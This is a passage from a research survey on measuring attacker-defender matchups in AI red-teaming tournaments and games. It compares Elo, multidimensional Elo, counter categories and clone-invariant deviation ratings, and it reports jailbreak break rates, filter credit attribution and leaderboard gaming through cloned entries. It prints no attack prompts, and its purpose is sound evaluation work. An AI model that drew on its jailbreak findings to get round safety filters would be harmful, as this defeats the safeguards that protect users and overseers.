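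Panfilov and colleagues note from earlier work that attacking models trained to jailbreak one target often do poorly against newer targets. By contrast, some strategies discovered by hand, such as spreading a request over several turns, work against many models. Attackers who know which defence they face can also adapt to it, which a later section covers.

Public competitions collect far more attempts, but their headline results are averages. Gray Swan, which ran an agent red-teaming challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute, published the share of chats in which participants broke each model's safeguards. For the models ranked 13th to 22nd, the rates ranged from 4.06% to 6.49%, each based on between 35,350 and 83,715 chats. With so many chats, chance in individual chats can't explain the gap between the lowest and highest of these rates.

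Each model's break rate is only an average of its column in the results matrix. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate of these ten models, breaking in 6.49% of chats, while Grok 2 broke in 4.15%. These rates don't show whether the attacks that broke Llama would also have broken Grok, or whether participants found a different weakness in each. To measure whether attacks transfer between models, organisers would have to replay each successful attack against every model and record the result for each.

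### Credit given to the wrong party

Some apparent matchup effects come from how organisers assign credit. A deployed defence often combines a language model with a separate filter that blocks dangerous prompts or edits the model's replies. When an attack fails, either one may have stopped it.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform that pits an attacking program against such a filter, with a target model behind it. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal filter had a perfect defence rate of 1.000 even though it blocked nothing, because the target model refused all 30 attacks unaided. The researchers saw the same thing in a second run with a different target model. They also report an attributed defence rate, which counts only the rounds in which the filter blocked a prompt or changed a reply. This rate was 0.000 for the minimal filter.

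Differences between models could look like a matchup effect between attacks and filters. Suppose an organiser puts a filter that blocks nothing in front of each of the two models that Jain and colleagues tested with password attacks and forged review scores. The filter in front of Claude Opus 4.6 would appear to stop every forgery, and the filter in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro would appear to stop most password attacks. A table of results by filter would show the ranking of two identical filters reversing between attacks, because of the models behind them.

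The target model had the largest effect in Shen and colleagues' own results. They tested four filters (two designs, each run with a large and a small model), each for 30 rounds per target. When the target was one model, probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one attack succeeded in 120 rounds across the four filters, and none succeeded against the weakest filter, so these results show almost nothing about which filter is best. When the target was Ministral 3B, a much smaller model, no attacks succeeded against either version of the stronger design, but 63% and 70% succeeded against the two versions of the minimal one. A fair comparison of filters therefore needs the same target behind each of them, and that target must not refuse every attack by itself.

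The attributed rate only partly solves the problem, because it also credits a filter for blocking attacks that the target would have refused anyway. In a six-round test, a filter from another developer blocked every attack and scored 1.000 on both measures, but this doesn't establish that the target needed it. When a filter blocks a prompt, ACEA still sends the prompt to the target and scores the reply without delivering it. An analyst can then count how many blocked attacks would have succeeded without the filter.

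Shen and colleagues' figures need wide error margins. Three runs of the same pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If the rounds were independent and equally likely to succeed, results this uneven would occur only a few per cent of the time. The attacker received hints based on earlier rounds, so the rounds probably weren't independent.

Attackers can get undeserved credit as well. In the Nova challenge, an attacker won a conversation whenever the assistant wrote code with a sufficiently serious security flaw, even if the assistant would have made the same mistake for an ordinary user. RedTWIZ scored 28.7% in the second tournament from the code-analysis program alone, and 34.93% once the organisers had added the human verdicts, so flawed code seems to account for much of its success. A defender that often writes insecure code would look especially vulnerable to coding attacks, even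 if no attacker had got past its refusals. Running the same program on each assistant's answers to harmless coding requests would show how many flaws it produces without an attack.

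## Can a rating with several numbers capture who beats whom?

A rating system can reproduce any results matrix, including one with cycles, if it gives each entrant enough numbers. This is useful only if the system needs far fewer numbers than the matrix has cells, and if organisers can estimate them from the contests they are able to run. The usual approach gives each entrant one score for general strength and a few more numbers for how it does against particular kinds of opponent.

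### Separating strength from matchups

Hamilton and colleagues' measure of intransitivity, described earlier, relies on splitting a table of log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) calculates this split for symmetric games such as Go by rating each player by its average log-odds against the whole field, including itself, with the log-odds against itself set to zero. The difference between two players' ratings is the transitive part of their log-odds, and the rest is cyclic. In rock-paper-scissors, all three ratings are zero, so the entire table is cyclic.

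The name "cyclic" is misleading, because this part measures any departure from additivity and can be large even when there are no cycles. In the earlier example with a clear order, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. The split rates A at 0.80, B at −0.04 and C at −0.76. These ratings put A ahead of C by 1.56 log-odds, but the true figure is 2.20, and the difference of 0.64 counts as cyclic. Over the three pairings, the cyclic part makes up 25% of the sum of squared log-odds.

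The version for attackers and defenders is

log-odds that attacker i beats defender j = μ + a_i − d_j + u_i · v_j

Here μ is the average log-odds over the whole matrix, which is one version of the net advantage. The scores a_i and d_j still measure general strength, but now relative to the average attacker and the average defender. The last term covers matchup effects. Each attacker has a short list of traits u_i, each defender has a list v_j of the same length, and the dot product multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. An attacker with a positive first trait does better than expected from its general strength against defenders whose first trait is also positive, and worse against those whose first trait is negative.

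To find these numbers, an analyst first averages all the log-odds to get μ. Each row's average minus μ gives an attacker's score, and μ minus each column's average gives a defender's. Subtracting μ and the attacker's score from each entry in the matrix, then adding the defender's score, leaves a table of matchup residuals. Singular value decomposition finds the column and row of numbers whose product comes closest to that table. The column contains each attacker's first trait, and the row contains each defender's. The analyst can repeat this step on what is left, and should stop when the remainder is no larger than chance would produce. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the same procedure for agents and tasks, using scores instead of log-odds.

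The example matrix splits like this:

| Pairing | Log-odds | μ | Attacker | Defender | Matchup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 against D1 | 2.20 | 0.09 | +0.31 | +0.58 | +1.21 |
| A1 against D2 | −1.39 | 0.09 | +0.31 | −0.58 | −1.21 |
| A2 against D1 | −0.85 | 0.09 | −0.31 | +0.58 | −1.21 |
| A2 against D2 | 0.41 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.58 | +1.21 |

The matchup residual has a magnitude of 1.21 log-odds (210 Elo points) in every cell. A single trait reproduces these residuals, with A1 and D1 at +1.1 and A2 and D2 at −1.1. By the sum of squares in each column, matchup effects account for about 77% of the variation around μ, differences between defenders for 18% and differences between attackers for 5%. A1's general lead over A2 is 0.63 log-odds. The matchup term adds 2.42 to that lead against D1 and subtracts 2.42 against D2, so A1 does better than A2 against D1 but worse against D2.

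This split puts attackers 16 Elo points ahead, while the Bradley-Terry fit in an earlier section had the two sides exactly even. They differ because the split averages log-odds and the Bradley-Terry fit matches total wins. The two methods agree when results are additive, but these results are not, so whether attackers have a small lead depends on which method the organiser chooses.

The perfect fit is expected, since the formula has four free numbers and the matrix has four cells. The formula is more useful for larger matrices. Ten attackers and ten defenders have 100 pairings, but a formula with two traits needs only 51 free numbers: 19 for the average and the general strengths, 17 for the first trait and 15 for the second. With three attackers and three defenders, as in Jain and colleagues' tournament, a formula with one trait already needs eight numbers for nine cells, so the organiser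 could just as easily report the full matrix.

### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues also turned their split into a rating that changes after every game, which they call multidimensional Elo. In its simplest form each player has an ordinary rating r and a position (x, y) on a map:

log-odds that i beats j = r_i − r_j + (x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j)

Swapping the two players reverses the sign of the last term. If rock, paper and scissors have equal ratings and are evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, each beats one neighbour and loses to the other.

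After a game, the system subtracts the predicted chance from the result to get the error. The ratings move as in ordinary Elo. Player i's x moves by the error times y_j, and its y by minus the error times x_j. Player j's x moves by minus the error times y_i, and its y by the error times x_i. After an unexpected win, the new positions raise the winner's predicted chance in a rematch. The positions can't all start at zero, because then they would never move.

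Each attacker and each defender needs only one number per trait. If attackers lie on the horizontal axis of the map and defenders on the vertical axis, the last term becomes x_i × y_j, the product of traits in the attacker-defender formula.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the system on eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. Three of them form a cycle, which ordinary Elo gets wrong in two pairings out of three:

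| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Across all eight programs, a measure of total error in the predicted win rates was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for multidimensional Elo. But multidimensional Elo used 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings, while Elo used eight, so a close fit was likely whether or not the extra numbers meant anything. The researchers don't report a test on pairings left out of the fit.

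### A second score for consistency

If a game has a clear order but isn't additive, a map is more than it needs. Bertrand and colleagues give each player a strength s and a consistency c:

log-odds that i beats j = c_i × c_j × (s_i − s_j)

If every consistency is 1, this is Elo. A player with high consistency nearly always beats weaker players and nearly always loses to stronger ones, while a player with low consistency wins close to half its games against either. In the earlier example that Elo ranks wrongly, player 1 wins 55% of its games against both rivals, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Strengths of 3.8, 2.8 and 0 with consistencies of 0.1, 2 and 0.53 reproduce all three win rates and rank player 1 first.

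As long as all consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, so these scores can't describe a cycle. An attacker-defender version would have the same limit. It could fit the "one order, not additive" matrix from the first section but not the example matrix.

Bertrand and colleagues derive the scores from a more general result. Any table of log-odds is a sum of simpler tables, each with the form x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j. They prove that, except in borderline cases, each simpler table either has a complete order or puts all the players in one cycle, and that at most one has an order. If the largest table has an order, they rewrite it in terms of the players' strengths and consistencies and treat the game as mainly transitive.

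This method can still get the order wrong. Vadori and Savani construct a game with a clear order of four players in which player 2 beats player 3 53% of the time. The strengths and consistencies give player 2 a 40% chance, which is closer than Elo's 35% but still makes player 3 the favorite. Another of their games also has a clear order, but it splits into two cyclic tables and no transitive one.

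Bertrand and colleagues tested when a second score helps by mixing a purely additive game with a purely cyclic one in different proportions, hiding 20% of the pairings and predicting them from the rest. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| System | Numbers per player | 100% additive | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
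|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 1 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 25 | 28 |
| Multidimensional Elo | 3 | 5 | 10 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| One pair of scores | 2 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 0 |
| Two pairs of scores | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

One pair of scores can describe an order or a cycle but not both, so it barely improves on Elo when a game mixes the two evenly. Two pairs cut the error from 19 points to 5. The comparison is unfair to multidimensional Elo because the version tested here fitted winning chances instead of log-odds. The original version, which fits log-odds, could match the purely additive game exactly.

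### Gains in real games

Vadori and Savani ran the same kind of test on nine games from the spinning-top study. For each game, they took up to 100 playing programs or strategies, hid 10% of the pairings and counted how often each rating system predicted the favourite correctly in the hidden pairings. Multidimensional Elo used seven numbers per player, and Bertrand and colleagues' method used three pairs of numbers. The last column shows the results for a neural network that Vadori and Savani designed to learn who beats whom before learning by how much.

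| Game | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Three pairs of scores | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blotto, 5 units on 3 fields | 54% | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| Blotto, larger version | 75% | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| Kuhn poker (a simple poker) | 80% | 90% | 91% | 84% |
| Go, small board | 80% | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| Quoridor, small board | 83% | 84% | 86% | 80% |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | 85% | 87% | 88% | 85% |
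| Connect Four | 86% | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 92% | 91% | 92% | 85% |
| Hex, small board | 93% | 89% | 91% | 85% |

The extra numbers helped most in the two Blotto games and in poker, where players hide their choices from each other. In the other six games they improved on Elo by at most six points, and in Hex they did a few points worse. Most of these smaller differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The average error in predicted win rates also fell by about a third or more in Blotto and poker, but hardly changed in tic-tac-toe or Hex. Security often involves hidden choices too, so the extra numbers may help there as well.

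The neural network fitted noise in its training data. It predicted the right favourite in 96–100% of the pairings used for training, and in most games this was a higher share than any other system's. On hidden pairings, it picked the favourite less accurately than plain Elo in five games, and its average error was larger than Elo's in eight. Vadori and Savani's headline figures of 95–99% combine the two sets, and 90% of those pairings come from training.

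### Counter categories

Lin and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (PvP means player versus player), replace the map with a few categories. Each player has an Elo rating and a probability of belonging to each category, and one shared table lists how much win probability each category gains or loses against every other. The prediction is the win probability from the Elo ratings plus the table's entry for the two players' most likely categories.

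After each match, the system updates the Elo ratings and computes the residual, which is the difference between the result and the Elo prediction. It randomly picks a category for each player according to that player's category probabilities, then moves the table's entry for those two categories slightly towards the residual. It also keeps a running average of each player's residuals against each category of opponent. The system finds the category whose row in the table best matches these averages and slightly raises the player's probability of belonging to it.

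The researchers tested this on two commercial games, using 1.26 million matches between the 45 civilisations of the strategy game Age of Empires II and 10.2 million between 91 Hearthstone decks. The table shows how often each system correctly rated one side as stronger, or the two as equal, in matches held back from training.

| System | Age of Empires II | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, K = 16 | 52.4% | 74.9% |
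| Elo, K = 0.1 | 64.7% | 81.3% |
| Multidimensional Elo, K = 16 | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| 3 categories | 66.5% | 81.5% |
| 9 categories | 68.7% | 85.7% |
| 27 categories | 71.3% | 90.9% |
| 81 categories | 75.0% | 94.4% |

With 81 categories, the system came within half a point of an earlier neural-network version that can't update after each match. But there are fewer than 81 civilisations and only slightly more than 81 decks, so the table can store nearly every pairing separately. With three categories, a real simplification, the system beat the better Elo by 1.8 points in one game and 0.2 in the other.

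Multidimensional Elo's poor scores are weak evidence about its formula. Lin and Wu ran it with K at 16, while their own system used steps equivalent to a K of 0.1. Lowering K from 16 to 0.1 was enough to raise plain Elo by 12 points in Age of Empires II. Lin and Wu also went through the training matches 100 times. In a live tournament, each result would be processed once, so the test doesn't show how quickly the categories would settle in real time.

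### What the extra numbers cost

A rating with several numbers needs more games per entrant. Lin and Wu also built an artificial game with 1,140 teams, each belonging to one of three types that counter one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Although three categories are right for this game, their system did no better than Elo with 3, 9 or 27 categories (56.4% in every case). Each team had only about 140 training matches, compared with tens of thousands for each civilisation. The choice of opponents matters too. In the example matrix, a new attacker that has met only D1 could be winning because it is strong or because its trait suits D1, and more contests against D1 won't show which.

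Extra numbers also fit chance results, which helps explain why Elo did so well in Tang and colleagues' forecasting test. When Bertrand and colleagues applied their method to StarCraft II matches between people, the second score, consistency, fitted noise so readily that they added a penalty for moving it away from 1. With the penalty, the method could still beat Elo, but by less than with computer players.

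The traits have no built-in meaning. Reversing the sign of a trait for every attacker and defender leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling the attackers' values and halving the defenders'. An analyst can also rotate two traits into infinitely many equivalent pairs. Somebody has to read the attacks at both ends of a trait's scale to learn that it stands for, say, skill at extracting passwords. Lin and Wu argue that players find categories easier to understand than lists of numbers, though a person still has to work out what the members of each category have in common.

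Finally, the traits don't rank the entrants. The general scores a_i rank the attackers, but only by their average over the defenders in the pool, and the next section shows how easily that average changes. Balduzzi and colleagues propose ranking entrants against an equilibrium mixture of opponents instead, which a later section explains. The ratings can still produce a ranking when the game itself has one. Among strong chess players who had met more than 80 times, Bertrand and colleagues found that all consistencies were positive, so the strengths ranked every player. The order was less clear for StarCraft players, even when the researchers kept only pairs with more than 200 games.

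### Printing the matchup share beside the rating

An organiser who doesn't want to publish traits can still publish the size of the matchup part, which tells readers how much the ranking leaves out. For the four small matrices in the first section, the figures are:

| Pattern | Matchup share of variation | Matchup effect per pairing (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0% | 0 |
| One order, not additive | 7% | 0.25 |
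| Rank reversal, no cycle | 85% | 0.69 |
| Four-cycle (the example matrix) | 77% | 1.21 |

The share is low when the attackers keep the same order and high when they swap places, so here it indicates rank reversals. It doesn't detect cycles, since the matrix without a cycle has the higher share. It also falls when a few very weak attackers enter, because they increase the differences in general strength. The effect per pairing is less sensitive to this, so the organiser should report both.

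Luck inflates both figures. Suppose the true results of ten attackers and ten defenders are additive, and the scores on each side have a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds. The matchup share would still be about a quarter with 20 contests per pairing, and under 4% with 200. To correct for this, an analyst can estimate each cell's squared standard error as 1/wins + 1/losses, multiply the average by (attackers − 1) × (defenders − 1), and subtract the result from the matchup sum of squares.

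Horal and colleagues tested two prepared jailbreak strategies against three models. Matchup effects account for 54% of the variation in log-odds, differences between the models for 43%, and the overall difference between the strategies for the remaining 3%, which is all that a ranking of the two strategies would capture. Correcting for chance lowers the matchup share by only about one percentage point, assuming 200 conversations for each pairing of strategy and model.

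## How far does a rating depend on which opponents were entered?

An entrant's average result describes its record against one pool, the set of attackers and defenders in the tournament. If results depend on the pairing, a different pool can produce a different ranking even though no system has changed.

### Copies change the order

In the example matrix, A1 beats D1 90% of the time and D2 20% of the time, while A2 beats them 30% and 60% of the time. Suppose the organiser enters several copies of one attacker:

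| Attackers in the pool | D1 loses | D2 loses | Higher Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three A1 for each A2 | 75% | 30% | D2, by 342 points |
| Equal numbers | 60% | 40% | D2, by 142 points |
| Three A2 for each A1 | 45% | 50% | D1, by 35 points |

D2 is the better defender as long as A1 makes up more than 30% of the attackers. Below that share, D1 is better.

Adding copies of an attacker doesn't change the order of the attackers, because they all still meet the same defenders. To move A2 above A1, someone would have to add copies of D2, which A2 usually beats, until D2 made up more than 60% of the defenders. A developer that can enter both attackers and defenders therefore has a reason to enter opponents that its own system usually beats.

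When results are additive, copies can't reverse the order on either side, but they do change the overall average. In the first section's additive matrix, D2 is always the stronger defender. Attackers win 66% of contests if there are three copies of A1 for each A2, and 49% if there are three copies of A2 for each A1, so the net advantage changes sign without any matchup effect. The fitted ratings of the four systems stay the same relative to one another, so an organiser can use them to calculate the average for any other pool.

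### Weights from real use

An organiser can try to weight each pairing by how often it occurs in practice. If attackers and defenders meet at random, the calculation is

attackers' overall win rate = sum over pairings of (attacker's share × defender's share × attacker's chance of winning)

If 80% of attackers are A1 and 80% of defenders are D1, the example matrix gives

0.64 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.68

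so attackers win 68% of contests. If 80% of defenders are D2 instead, attackers win 38%. The plain average of 50% describes neither situation. A weighted figure can therefore register a real shift in the balance when organisations replace one defence with another, even if nobody invents anything new.

Attackers often choose their targets, in which case the share of each system is not enough to determine how often attackers win. In the first case, with 80% A1 and 80% D1, attackers would win 84% of contests instead of 68% if A1 attacked only D1 and A2 attacked only D2. An organiser would need to know how often each pairing occurs, which is harder to find out than how common each system is.

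Surveys or sales figures could show how common each defender is. Incident records could show the same for attackers, but they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. They also cover attacks on last year's defences, and attackers may switch methods when the defences change.

Using data from real use doesn't solve this problem, as Chatbot Arena shows. Visitors to the site write prompts and vote on language models' answers, but Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, point out that these visitors may not represent the people who use language models or the tasks they need done. The platform picks both models in each contest and changes its sampling weights as models arrive and retire, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that in early 2025 a single model from Google or OpenAI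 could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for a model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

If the weights are unknown, an organiser can report a range. When 80% of defenders are D1, A1 wins 76% of its contests and A2 wins 36%, so the attackers' overall win rate lies between those two figures. When 80% are D2, it lies between 34% and 54%. Both ranges include 50%, so it is impossible to tell which side is ahead without knowing the attackers' shares. In the first section's matrix with a rank reversal but no cycle, attackers win more than half the time in every pairing, so they are ahead under any weights. Another option is to use the weights that strategic players would choose, which the next section explains.

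### Why developers enter near-copies

Clones, which are entrants that perform almost identically to another entrant, can make Elo's predictions less accurate even when there is a clear order. In the earlier example from Lanctot and colleagues, where B ranks between A and C, A beats C 90% of the time but Elo predicts only 78%. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction falls to 63%, because the close contests against B now have the most weight in the fit.

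Developers have a second reason to enter clones. Each copy gets its own set of contests, so one may score well by chance, and the developer can advertise that score. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Chatbot Arena twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had an error margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is to be expected by chance, but the leaderboard would still show the two copies at different ranks.

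The incentive is stronger if developers can hide the low scores. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena leading up to the release of Llama 4. The models probably differed from one another, so the best score would have reflected both real improvement and luck. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a developer can benefit from entering clones of its model even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. The result holds for a model with some chance of coming first, provided the field is large enough and each pair gets enough votes. In their simplest example, every model is equally good. If ten developers enter one model each, each developer has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies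 instead, its chance rises to 36% (5 in 14).

They also simulated votes using scores published by Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on 1 January 2026. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, and for models whose scores were close to those of many others. Published attacker-defender tournaments often have few contests per pairing, so the same problem could arise there, although no source here documents anyone exploiting it.

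More data reduce the role of luck only if the errors are independent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates how many Elo points a developer can expect to gain by submitting many variants and reporting the best. At 3,464 votes per model, the median number when a model joins the leaderboard, the projected gain is 10 points with human voters and 41 with a single language-model judge. A judge with a fixed prompt keeps the same preferences however many answers it evaluates, so a developer can select the variant that fits those preferences. Entrants could use the same strategy in tournaments that score attacks with a single automated judge.

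Hays and colleagues propose requiring each developer to rank its own models before the results are known. No model may then score higher than any model its developer ranked above it. If a developer enters two copies of a model and the lower-ranked copy scores higher by luck, the rule lowers its score to match the other's, so the developer gains nothing from the extra entry. However, a developer may not know which of its models is better, and a wrong ranking can lower a good model's score. The researchers therefore suggest a version that applies the rule only where the models' confidence intervals overlap.

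This remedy reduces the effect of luck, but it would not stop anyone from raising A2's rank in the example matrix by entering extra copies of D2. With two copies of D2 for each copy of D1, A2 ranks above A1 even when every win rate is known exactly.

### Treating opponents as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose running an evaluation like an election. Each task or opponent counts as a voter whose ballot ranks the entrants, and a voting rule combines the ballots. To rank attackers, an organiser would make one ballot per defender, ranking the attackers by their success against that defender. In the example matrix, A1 comes first on D1's ballot and A2 on D2's, so the attackers tie.

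Ballots record only the order, so A1's lead of 60 percentage points against D1 counts for as much as A2's lead of 40 points against D2. This is useful when tasks have different scoring systems, since nobody has to convert a stolen password and a planted bug to a common scale. But the method can't measure a net advantage, because attackers and defenders never appear on the same ballot.

Under some voting rules, adding a clone of one candidate can change the winner. One example is the Borda rule, which gives points for each position on a ballot. Suppose each defender counts as a ballot that ranks attackers from most to least effective against it, and A1 ranks above A2 on three ballots and below it on two. With one point for first place, A1 wins by 3 to 2. Suppose a slightly weaker copy of A2 is then entered and ranks just behind A2 on every ballot. First place now earns two points and second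 place earns one, so A2 gets 7 points, A1 gets 6 and the copy gets 2. A2 wins, although A1 still ranks above it on three of the five ballots.

According to Lanctot and colleagues, three of the rules they tested resist clones: ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries. All three start by comparing entrants two at a time, so A1 would still win here. Ranked pairs accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle. Schulze compares chains of majorities by the smallest majority in each. A maximal lottery gives each entrant a probability, chosen so that an entrant drawn at random wins, on average, at least as many ballots as it loses against any rival.

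The differences between these rules matter when the majorities form a cycle, as in the earlier case of three arenas that rank three models in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. If each arena is a voter, all the majorities are the same size, so ranked pairs and Schulze need a tie-break to name a winner. The maximal lottery gives each model a probability of one third. If some majorities were larger, ranked pairs would discard the smallest and produce an order, and a reader who saw only that order would not know there had been a cycle.

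Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries for this reason. To get a full ranking, they remove the winners and hold a new lottery among the remaining entrants, so entrants that can't be separated share a level. When they applied this to 25 language models on eight tasks, each of the first six levels had a single winner, and two models shared the seventh. In another test, nine voting rules ranked eight game-playing agents by their results in 54 Atari games. The choice of rule made little difference there. All nine gave the same order except for one agent, A3C, which ranked anywhere from second to fifth.

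Clone resistance here protects only against copies of the candidates. If attackers vote on defenders in the example matrix, three copies of A1 outvote one A2 and put D2 first, while three copies of A2 put D1 first. Lanctot and colleagues accept this effect of duplicate voters because it lets an evaluator give important tasks more weight. Liu, Gemp and colleagues object in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) that it leaves open platforms exposed, since anyone can submit the same kind of prompt many times.

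### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues designed deviation ratings so that copies on any side make no difference. They treat the evaluation as a game and imagine a coordinator who randomly picks a strategy for every player, possibly linking the players' choices. A strategy's deviation gain is the average amount a player would gain by always using that strategy and ignoring the coordinator:

deviation gain of strategy s = average payoff from always playing s − average payoff from following the coordinator

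If no strategy has a positive gain, the coordinator's plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Many plans may qualify, so the method selects the most stable one. It first makes the largest gain as small as possible and fixes the gains that can't go any lower. It then repeats this for the remaining strategies until every strategy has a fixed gain, which is its rating. Ratings are never above zero, and higher is better.

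If the attacker's payoff is its chance of winning, all four entrants in the example matrix have a rating of zero. An additional attacker that beat each defender only 20% of the time would be rated −0.28. Adding copies of A1 or D1 changes none of these ratings. A player can gain nothing from a copy that it couldn't already gain from the original, and the coordinator can split the original's probability among the copies without changing anyone's payoff. Marris and colleagues use this argument to prove that the ratings are clone-invariant, meaning that adding copies leaves every rating unchanged.

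In one test of deviation ratings, researchers used a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same move. Ranking strategies by average score put rock first. When the researchers filled the pool with strategies that mostly played paper, the same method put scissors first. Deviation ratings rated all the strategies equally in both pools. The researchers also used deviation ratings to compare language models on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks, with results from August 2024. Four models tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each was strong on a different task, which a ranking by average score does not show.

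It is less clear that deviation ratings lead to better systems. Marris and colleagues repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter of a small population of game strategies with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, both plain averages and deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium. Only deviation ratings did so in a game that was not zero-sum. Most attacker-defender tournaments are zero-sum, and the experiment showed no clear benefit from using deviation ratings instead of averages in that kind of game.

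### When copies are prompts

Liu and colleagues tested a related method on language models. In their game, one player chooses a prompt, a second (the "king") chooses a model, and a third (the "rebel") chooses a model to challenge it. The king and the rebel each gain when their model gives the better answer, and the rebel receives a penalty for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player gains when one answer is clearly better than the other. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium.

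Games like this can have many equilibria. The usual way of choosing one favours spreading probability evenly over the available options, so it is not clone-invariant. With one copy of option A and nine of option B, an even spread gives B 90% of the probability. Liu and colleagues instead use affinity entropy, which measures how similarly two options perform against everything else and treats exact copies as a single option, so A and B get half each.

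They applied the method to 17 models and 500 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers and also came first in the ranking. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo rank had dropped sharply, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking after 500. They warn that a model may prefer its own answers, so the ranking is not an objective assessment. The test with added copies is more convincing because the judge was the same before and after.

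The guarantee covers exact copies, but people who flood a pool will usually submit slight variations. Liu and colleagues report that their rankings change only gradually when the copies are inexact. An organiser still has to decide how similar two attacks must be to count as one, which affects the result.

Whether copies should count depends on how the pool came about. If it is a fair sample of real attacks, a method that appears a hundred times is probably common, and a clone-invariant rating discards that information. Weights based on real use suit this kind of pool. Clone invariance suits a pool that anyone can enter, where a hundred appearances may only mean that somebody kept submitting the same method.

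### Scores against fixed opponents

Other entrants don't affect a score if everyone faces the same reference opponents, as in the SWE-Duel check that ran every attacker's tasks against one defender. The CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions for automated network defenders, also work this way. Defenders protect a simulated network from scripted attackers. A perfect score is zero, and defenders lose points for each machine an attacker controls and for using Restore, an action that resets a machine to a clean state.

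In the second challenge, in 2022, a defender's score was its total over three attackers and three game lengths. One attacker, BLine, knew the network in advance. Another, Meander, had to explore it and took over one section at a time. The third did nothing. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) trained six defenders for the challenge and describe them in *Beyond CAGE*. The table shows the points four of them lost over the three game lengths.

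| Defender | Lost to BLine | Lost to Meander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | 21.0 | 36.1 | 57.1 |
| Transfer Learning | 34.9 | 35.0 | 69.9 |
| Tuned PPO | 30.0 | 43.5 | 73.4 |
| HPPO | 30.9 | 89.3 | 120.2 |

Transfer Learning, which had trained mostly against Meander, did better than Tuned PPO against Meander and worse against BLine. It ranks higher in the total, which weights both attackers equally, but Tuned PPO would rank higher if BLine made up more than about 63% of attacks. Multi-Ensemble would lose its lead over Transfer Learning only if Meander made up at least 93% of attacks. Readers can calculate these thresholds because Wolk and colleagues published the results for each attacker. They also warn that results varied a good deal with the random seed.

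Developers can train against reference opponents they know, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity. Wolk and colleagues tested this with a new attacker, RandomMeander, which can waste turns by attacking machines it already controls. It did less damage than Meander against all three simple, untrained defenders, but more against five of the six trained ones. For example, Tuned PPO's loss in 100-step games rose from 22.8 points against Meander to 37.5 against RandomMeander. Which attacker does more damage therefore depends on the defender, and testing only against simple defenders would have wrongly identified Meander as the greater threat.

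The fourth challenge uses a single scripted attacker and ranks defenders by their average score. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders other researchers use as reference points. They then tried a modified attacker that gains full control of machines sooner and spends more of its time causing damage.

| Defender | Lost to the standard attacker | Lost to the modified attacker |
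|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 187 | 1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | 136 | 843 |

Both defenders lost about six times as many points against one attacker as against the other, but H-MARL Expert stayed ahead. A score of −136 is therefore of little use for judging how well a network would withstand a different attacker. The order was more stable than the scores, but two defenders and two attackers are too few to show that this is usual.

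The scoring rules matter as much as the attacker. The simulator deducts one point each time a defender requests a Restore, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables don't list. Rice and colleagues calculate that this penalty accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points by which H-MARL Expert leads the other defender against the standard attacker. Most of its lead therefore comes from requesting fewer Restores.

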